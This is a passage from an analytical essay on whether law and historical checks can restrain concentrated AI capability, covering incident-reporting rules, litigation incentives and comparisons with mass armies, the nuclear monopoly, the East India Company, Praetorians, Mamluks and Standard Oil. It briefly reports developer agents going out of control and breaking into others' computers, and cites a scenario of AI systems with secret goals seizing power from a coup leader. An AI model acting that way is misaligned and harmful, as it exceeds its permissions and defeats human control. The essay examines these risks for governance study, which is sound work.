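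Australia's planned regulator comes closest to addressing the delay in the Medicare case. On 10 November the government said that developers would have to notify it quickly about incidents, including "misaligned behavior", in which a model acts against its developer's intentions (ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026)). It also wants to penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models, and plans to introduce the rules to parliament in 2027. Until then, companies largely decide for themselves whether to tell Australia, though OpenAI and Anthropic say they would welcome a legal duty.

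### A few large defendants

Concentration may make it easier in some ways for injured people to enforce their rights. OpenAI has an address, a bank account and records of what its agents did. It says it is spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for incidents. Someone who attacks a hospital with an open-weight model on a home computer will not search for incidents, and probably could not pay for the damage.

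The table compares these defendants, using invented probabilities for a victim who has lost $10,000:

| Who ran the agent | Victim finds out | Identifies the defendant | Proves the case | Defendant can pay | Average recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer that reports the incident | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% | $5,000 |
| A developer that keeps quiet | 50% | 20% | 50% | 100% | $500 |
| An anonymous user | 50% | 2% | 80% | 25% | $20 |

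The case against the anonymous user is easier to prove, because a person who orders an attack plainly intends it, but the victim rarely gets the chance to prove it. She is better off with a claim against the large developer even if it doesn't report the incident, though with these figures she recovers ten times as much if it does.

European data protection law provides evidence that regulators can change how a very large company behaves. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (Mei and Broyde, 2025) describes how Meta, Facebook's parent company, rebuilt its data systems to comply. Meta earns about a quarter of its revenue in Europe and had paid or faced more than €2.5 billion in fines, including €1.2 billion in May 2023 for unlawful data transfers. Compliance protects people's rights whatever the motive, and Mei and Broyde think such companies comply because disobedience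 is expensive, not because they admire European values.

But everyone already knew that Meta was sending Europeans' data to the United States, so regulators didn't have to discover it. The dispute was about whether it was legal. In the Medicare case, the agency didn't know anything had happened, and a regulator can hardly impose a large fine for an incident that nobody has reported to it.

Governments also want investment from large developers. Australia is encouraging AI companies to train models there, partly because it expects this to give the authorities more influence over the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are waiting for clearance for large Australian data centres whose computing power they have agreed to buy. The government could make clearance conditional on better behaviour, or it could be lenient with the companies for fear of losing the investment. Veitch cites a similar concern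 from Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission, who notes that governments are often these companies' customers and that enforcement agencies tend to be small and confined to one territory.

A duty to report incidents is also hard to enforce. Suppose a developer faces a $15 million fine for concealing an incident, while reporting it would cost $2 million in claims and lost business. If the developer cares only about money, it will stay silent unless it thinks the chance of exposure is above about 13%. Exposure is more likely if inspectors can read the developer's logs, if victims can spot an intrusion, as Hugging Face did, or if employees will talk to a reporter, as some did about the wiki. A developer that replaces its staff with AI agents will have fewer such employees.

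## Where comparisons with earlier concentrations of power fail

OpenAI is far from the first company to know more about its own conduct than regulators do. In 1911 the US Supreme Court broke up one such company, Standard Oil, which could suggest that the law will cope with AI developers too. The East India Company, which had its own army and ruled much of India, could suggest the opposite. Such a comparison carries weight only if the older power resembles concentrated AI capability in the respects that decide whether anyone can check it. Five questions matter most:

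- How many people did it take to use the power? If it took thousands, some of them could refuse.
- How fast could rivals copy it? A lead of four years gives its holder far less than a lead of forty.
- Could outsiders see it? People can't sue over, vote against or inspect something they don't know about.
- Did its holder also command lawful force? A company without soldiers has to obey a court sooner or later, but a government may not.
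- Could the people subject to it leave, or withhold something it needed?

A case can differ from AI on one of these points and still be informative about the others, so it helps to identify the exact step where each comparison fails.

### Mass armies and the vote

From the late nineteenth century, great powers fought wars with armies of millions, and many countries gave the vote to nearly all men. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) connects these developments. It argues that states have served citizens largely because they depended on citizens' labour, taxes and military service, and that needing a motivated army gave states a reason to extend political rights. If AI ends that dependence, the paper argues, states will lose that reason. The historian Harold James (2023) similarly thinks both world wars widened the franchise because governments had to reward soldiers and their families for their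 sacrifices.

There is good evidence for the first half of this argument, that technology decides how many soldiers a state needs. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) uses data on thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Before railways, a large army had to live off the land it marched through, and an army of millions would soon have starved. In 1859 France became the first country to use railways heavily in a war. From then on, great powers at war had about 2 million more soldiers on average, and the share of the population in uniform was about two percentage points higher. The share had averaged only 1.7% in nineteenth-century wars, so this was a large rise. Each extra 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers.

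The French Revolution, which many scholars credit with inventing the mass army, made much less difference to army size. France had about 732,000 soldiers in 1794, or 2.7% of its population, and more than five million in 1918.

After 1970, when modern cruise missiles let states strike precisely from far away, the share of people in uniform fell by about as much as it had risen. This part of the evidence is weaker, because great powers fought few wars after 1970 and the link with cruise missiles disappears if one leaves out both world wars.

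The second half of the argument is that states gave men the vote in exchange for military service. Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, tested this on countries where some men still could not vote. When a country had conscription and was at war, the chance that it would extend the vote to more men was 11.9% a year, compared with 2.3% with conscription in peacetime and about 1.5% without conscription. Over a four-year war, the chance was about 40% with conscription and 6% without. But conscription did not make other democratic reforms more likely, and it did not protect democracies from coups. So even if soldiers could bargain for the vote, they didn't necessarily get a government that respected it.

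Britain's 1918 voting reform only partly fits the idea that states grant rights in return for service. Parliament acted partly because millions of returning soldiers did not meet the property and residence rules for voting, according to UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Act 1918*. It let servicemen vote at 19, two years earlier than other men, and took the vote away from conscientious objectors for five years, as UK Parliament's *The vote for some* explains. Here the vote looks very much like a reward for military service. But the electorate grew from 7.7 million to 21.4 million, and women made up 43% of the new total, so about two-thirds of the new voters were women, whom the army had not conscripted. Ingesson and colleagues attribute their inclusion mainly to their work for the war effort, which would also fit the idea that states reward people they need. But Parliament left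 out women under 30, many of whom had worked in munitions factories, and this fits the idea less well.

Governments may also have extended the vote for other reasons. Aidt and Jensen (2014) found that European governments between 1820 and 1938 tended to do so when revolutions in neighbouring countries made them fear one at home, though they also found some evidence that war played a part. Causation could also have run the other way, with voting rights helping states raise armies. In Onorato and colleagues' data, democracies at war had a larger share of their people in the military.

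The comparison fails as a warning about AI because states that granted rights when they needed soldiers do not necessarily take those rights away when the need ends. In 1971 the United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18, partly because the army was drafting men too young to vote. It ended the draft two years later, and 18-year-olds have kept the vote. Once people have a right, they can use it to defend that right, and politicians who want their votes have a reason to help.

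The end of the American draft is little reassurance about AI, because the government still needed 18-year-olds as workers and taxpayers after it stopped drafting them. The end of mass armies removed one kind of dependence, while AI might remove several at once. *Gradual Disempowerment* offers oil states as a closer parallel, because governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Technology has also changed how much rulers need ordinary people, since railways created a need for them that missiles later reduced. Anyone who argues that rulers will always have this need because they always have had it must explain why it should now be permanent.

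### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic weapons from its first test in July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. This monopoly may be a poor guide to what a large lead in AI would do for its holder. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a country with superintelligent AI might dominate the rest of the world, perhaps by developing weapons that change the strategic balance at least as much as nuclear weapons did. They add that whoever seized power in such a country might use AI to keep it indefinitely.

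The American nuclear monopoly lasted just over four years, so it gives little support to the idea of indefinite dominance. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, a figure Hadshar uses to show how many people large undertakings have needed. One of its scientists, Klaus Fuchs, passed details of the design to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb closely copied an American one. American intelligence had thought 1953 the most likely year for a Soviet bomb.

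The United States had only limited control over other countries during its nuclear monopoly. In mid-1946 it had about nine bombs, and a team of 39 needed about two days to assemble one. The stockpile was so secret that President Truman did not get a full account of it until April 1947. In June 1948, when the United States had about 50 bombs, the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin anyway. Truman supplied the city by air instead of using the bombs or openly threatening to use them.

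Some newer weapons are even easier to copy. Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that software, off-the-shelf electronics and distributed manufacturing now let middle powers and armed groups buy precision weapons cheaply. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) cites an estimate that Ukraine lost about 10,000 drones a month in 2023, and reports that President Zelenskyy wanted a million more for 2024. Russia turned to Iran for help building its own. When armies lose thousands of a weapon, its design is hard to keep secret because the enemy can collect the wreckage.

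The four-year American monopoly on the atomic bomb doesn't tell us how long a lead in AI would last. An atomic bomb can't help design a better bomb, but an AI system that can do AI research might help its owner pull further ahead. Hadshar thinks this could give one developer a lasting advantage if rivals started far enough behind. Today's gap of months between the leading models and open ones isn't a reliable guide either, because it arose while people still did much of the research.

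A more basic difference is that a nuclear bomb is almost useless for governing one's own citizens. Truman could not have used one to collect a fine, find the organisers of a protest or seize a pickup truck. He needed clerks and police officers for that, as he had before 1945. AI could do some of their work, and it could also help design weapons. So even a precise account of how the nuclear monopoly affected Soviet leaders would not show how concentrated AI capability might affect the rights of people at home.

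### The Baruch Plan

The United States also offered to give up its monopoly on atomic weapons. In June 1946 its representative at the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from uranium mining onwards, and inspect the rest. No country would be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would hand over its bombs once the controls were working.

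The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned and existing ones destroyed first, and it would not give up its veto. In December a UN commission backed the American proposal by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further, because it could not work without Soviet agreement.

Supporters of an international body to control the most capable AI systems would have an obvious model in the plan, and opponents would naturally cite its failure. The quarrel over who should go first seems likely to recur. A country that leads in AI would want to keep its best systems until inspectors had access to everyone else's, and its rivals would suspect that it never meant to give up its own.

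The comparison is weaker for inspection. An inspector in the 1940s would have looked for mines, reactors and enrichment plants, which are large and hard to move. The computers that train the most capable AI models are also large, so inspectors could probably find many of them. But the trained model is a file that someone can copy onto ordinary storage drives. A country could dismantle a bomb in front of witnesses, but it could not easily prove that it had deleted every copy of a model. An AI treaty could therefore adopt the plan's rules for production more easily than its rules for disposing of existing weapons.

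### The East India Company

The English East India Company began without an army, whereas the United States government already had one when it built the atomic bomb. Queen Elizabeth I chartered the Company on the last day of 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. It gradually built up forces to guard its trading posts, and in 1757 they defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces. By the early 1800s it had roughly 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian.

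This history could show that a private company can become a government, which is what some people fear from AI developers. It could also show that a legislature can eventually bring such a company under control:

| Year | What Parliament did |
|---|---|
| 1773 | Lent the nearly bankrupt Company £1.4 million and began to regulate its rule in India |
| 1784 | Set up a government board to supervise its political decisions |
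| 1813 | Ended its monopoly on trade with India, apart from tea |
| 1833 | Ended its remaining trading business |
| 1858 | Transferred its territory and army to the Crown |

The East India Company and today's AI companies are similar in some ways. The British government had a financial interest in the Company, which agreed in 1767 to pay the Treasury £400,000 a year, and many members of Parliament owned its shares. Governments that hope for AI investment or buy AI for their armies have similar reasons to be lenient. Parliament also struggled to find out what the Company was doing, because a letter from Calcutta could take six months to reach London.

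The alarming version of the comparison with the East India Company fails on armies and taxes. The Company could take a farmer's crop because two governments had given it legal powers and it had an army to enforce them. An AI developer has neither those powers nor an army. It can cut off a customer or, as in the summer of 2026, lose control of agents that break into other people's computers, but it can't lawfully send anyone to collect a tax. To rule as the Company did, it would need a government to grant it such powers, or enough control over a government's machines to rule without that grant.

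The reassuring comparison with the East India Company depends on the means Parliament had to impose its terms. The Company needed Parliament's money in 1773 and needed Parliament to renew its charter about every twenty years. A legislature has fewer such opportunities to impose terms on an AI developer that can raise money from investors and doesn't need its legal existence renewed.

Parliament also did much less for the people the Company ruled than for the people who had invested in it. A famine in Bengal in 1769 and 1770 killed at least a million people, and by some estimates several times as many, while the Company went on collecting taxes. Parliament stepped in two or three years later, when the Company ran out of money. No one in Bengal could vote for a member of Parliament. People who live under a foreign developer's AI system might be in a similar position if the developer's own government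 is the only one that can control it.

The final step depended on soldiers refusing an order. In the spring of 1857, Indian cavalrymen at Meerut, 85 in all, refused to use new cartridges that they believed contained cow and pig fat. Their officers imprisoned them, and on 10 May their comrades freed them and started an uprising that spread across northern India. British regiments and other Indian troops defeated it with great brutality. India did not become free, but Parliament decided that the Company could no longer be trusted to govern. If the Company's army had consisted of obedient machines, the uprising that finally made Parliament act would not have happened.

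### Praetorians and Mamluks

Some rulers have tried to deal with disloyal soldiers by keeping a force that depends entirely on the ruler. The Roman emperor Augustus created the Praetorian Guard to protect himself and his successors. In AD 41, guardsmen helped kill the emperor Caligula and made his uncle Claudius emperor. Claudius gave each guardsman 15,000 sesterces, about five years' pay. In 193 they murdered the emperor Pertinax and in effect auctioned the empire to Didius Julianus, who offered 25,000 sesterces a man and ruled for about two months.

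Medieval Egypt had a similar experience with Mamluks. Rulers bought them as enslaved boys, mostly from the steppes north of the Black Sea, and trained them as soldiers. The boys had no relatives in Egypt who might turn them against their master. Sultan al-Salih Ayyub built a regiment of about 1,000. He died in November 1249, and the following May his Mamluks killed his son and heir, Turanshah. Mamluks then ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

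Al-Salih wanted Mamluks because they had no relatives among the people they might be ordered to suppress, and a ruler might want AI soldiers for much the same reason. The comparison could therefore serve as a warning that armed servants end up as rulers. Davidson and colleagues describe a version of this in which a coup leader relies on AI systems that secretly have their own goals. The coup might succeed at first, and the systems might then seize power from the leader.

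However, the history of these guards shows only that armed servants can take power, not that an AI system would want to. The Praetorians wanted money and resented Pertinax's attempts to discipline them. The Mamluks feared that Turanshah would replace them with his own favourites. An AI system has no comparable pay or career to protect. It might acquire unwanted goals during training, but researchers can only find that out by studying AI systems. For someone already worried about such goals, the Mamluks are a reason not to give a force like this all the weapons.

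The same history offers little reassurance about AI, because a dictator whose AI system reliably obeyed him would escape the dependence on others that earlier rulers could not. A ruler who replaced his army with a guard still had to keep the guard happy, as Myerson's ruler had to satisfy his captains and Claudius had to pay his guards large sums. Even in Rome, that dependence did little for anyone but the guards, who used their power over emperors to get money for themselves.

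Rome also had armies outside the Praetorian Guard. When Didius Julianus bought the throne, Septimius Severus marched on the city with legions from the Danube, disarmed the Praetorians without a battle and replaced them with his own men. He could do this because the legions had different commanders and loyalties from the guard. An army that ran on copies of one AI model might have no similarly independent force.

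### Standard Oil

Standard Oil is a better match for most of today's AI developers because it had no soldiers or territory. It was founded in 1870 and within about ten years controlled roughly 90% of American oil refining. The federal government sued it in 1906 for monopolising the trade. In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order to break it up, and the company split into 34 firms.

Standard Oil is one of the best precedents for the view that competition law can deal with AI developers. It was one of the richest companies in the world, yet it obeyed when the court ruled against it, and the government did not have to use force.

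Standard Oil's suppliers had also fought it, long before the government did. Early in 1872, Pennsylvania oil producers learned that the railroads had secretly agreed to give Standard and a few other refiners large discounts and a share of what their competitors paid for freight. The producers refused to sell oil to the refiners in the scheme. After about six weeks the railroads gave in, and the state cancelled the charter of the company behind the plan. This was collective punishment in the economists' sense, and it worked because refineries cannot run without crude oil. But it did not stop Rockefeller, who bought 22 of his 26 competitors in Cleveland around the same time.

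The comparison with AI is weaker in several respects, one of which is speed. The government took four and a half years to win its case, and by then Standard's share of refining had already fallen to about 65%, partly because other companies had found oil in Texas. That decline is evidence against assuming that a dominant AI developer would stay dominant. But because the court broke up a monopoly that was already shrinking, the case is little evidence of whether a court could act in time against a company whose lead was still growing. Any AI model that such a company was selling when the lawsuit began would probably be obsolete by the time of the judgment.

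Breaking up an AI company would also work differently from breaking up Standard Oil. Each refinery could go to only one of the 34 new companies, but 34 AI companies could all have a copy of the same model. A court could therefore create new competitors almost at once, provided it also divided the computers and staff. However, if the model could help someone attack hospitals, 34 organisations would have to guard it instead of one. Rockefeller and Standard Oil's other shareholders received shares in all of the new companies, and he became richer than ever. A court that wanted to spread control over AI would therefore have to divide the ownership as well as the company.

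The comparison fails completely if the holder of the capability also commands lawful force. Standard Oil obeyed because the government could seize its property and the company had no means to stop it. If a government agency had run the refineries, or if the army had been unable to operate without Standard's cooperation, the judges would have found it much harder to enforce their order. So the case is good evidence about a developer that sells mostly to businesses and the public, poor evidence about one whose systems run the police, and no evidence about a president who personally controls those systems.

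### The cases side by side

The last row of the table gives a rough judgment about concentrated AI capability, which could change quickly.

| Case | People needed to use the power | Time for rivals to catch up | Visible to outsiders | Lawful force | What others could withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass armies | Millions | A few decades | Yes | Yes | Service, work and taxes |
| US nuclear monopoly | Many to build the bomb, few to drop it | Four years | The bomb, but not the stockpile | Yes | Soviet agreement to controls |
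| East India Company | About 200,000 soldiers | Rivals had armies too | Months late in London | Yes | Soldiers' obedience; Parliament's loans and charter |
| Praetorians and Mamluks | About 1,000 to 10,000 | Months in Rome, centuries in Egypt | Yes | Yes | Little, except by other armies |
| Standard Oil | Thousands of workers | About 30 years | Partly | No | Crude oil and custom |
| Concentrated AI capability | Fewer as AI improves | Months now, unknown later | Partly | Only if a government holds it or lends its force | Less as AI replaces work |

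The earlier cases still support a fairly modest lesson about leverage. Oil producers, Indian soldiers and the British Parliament each made a much stronger organisation change course when they held something it needed, while people in Bengal who had nothing the Company feared to lose got little help. The cases also give some reason to doubt that a lead will last just because it is large, and some reason to expect courts to succeed against companies that have no armed force of their own. They can't show whether AI will leave ordinary people with anything the powerful need, because in all of them the powerful still depended on human work.
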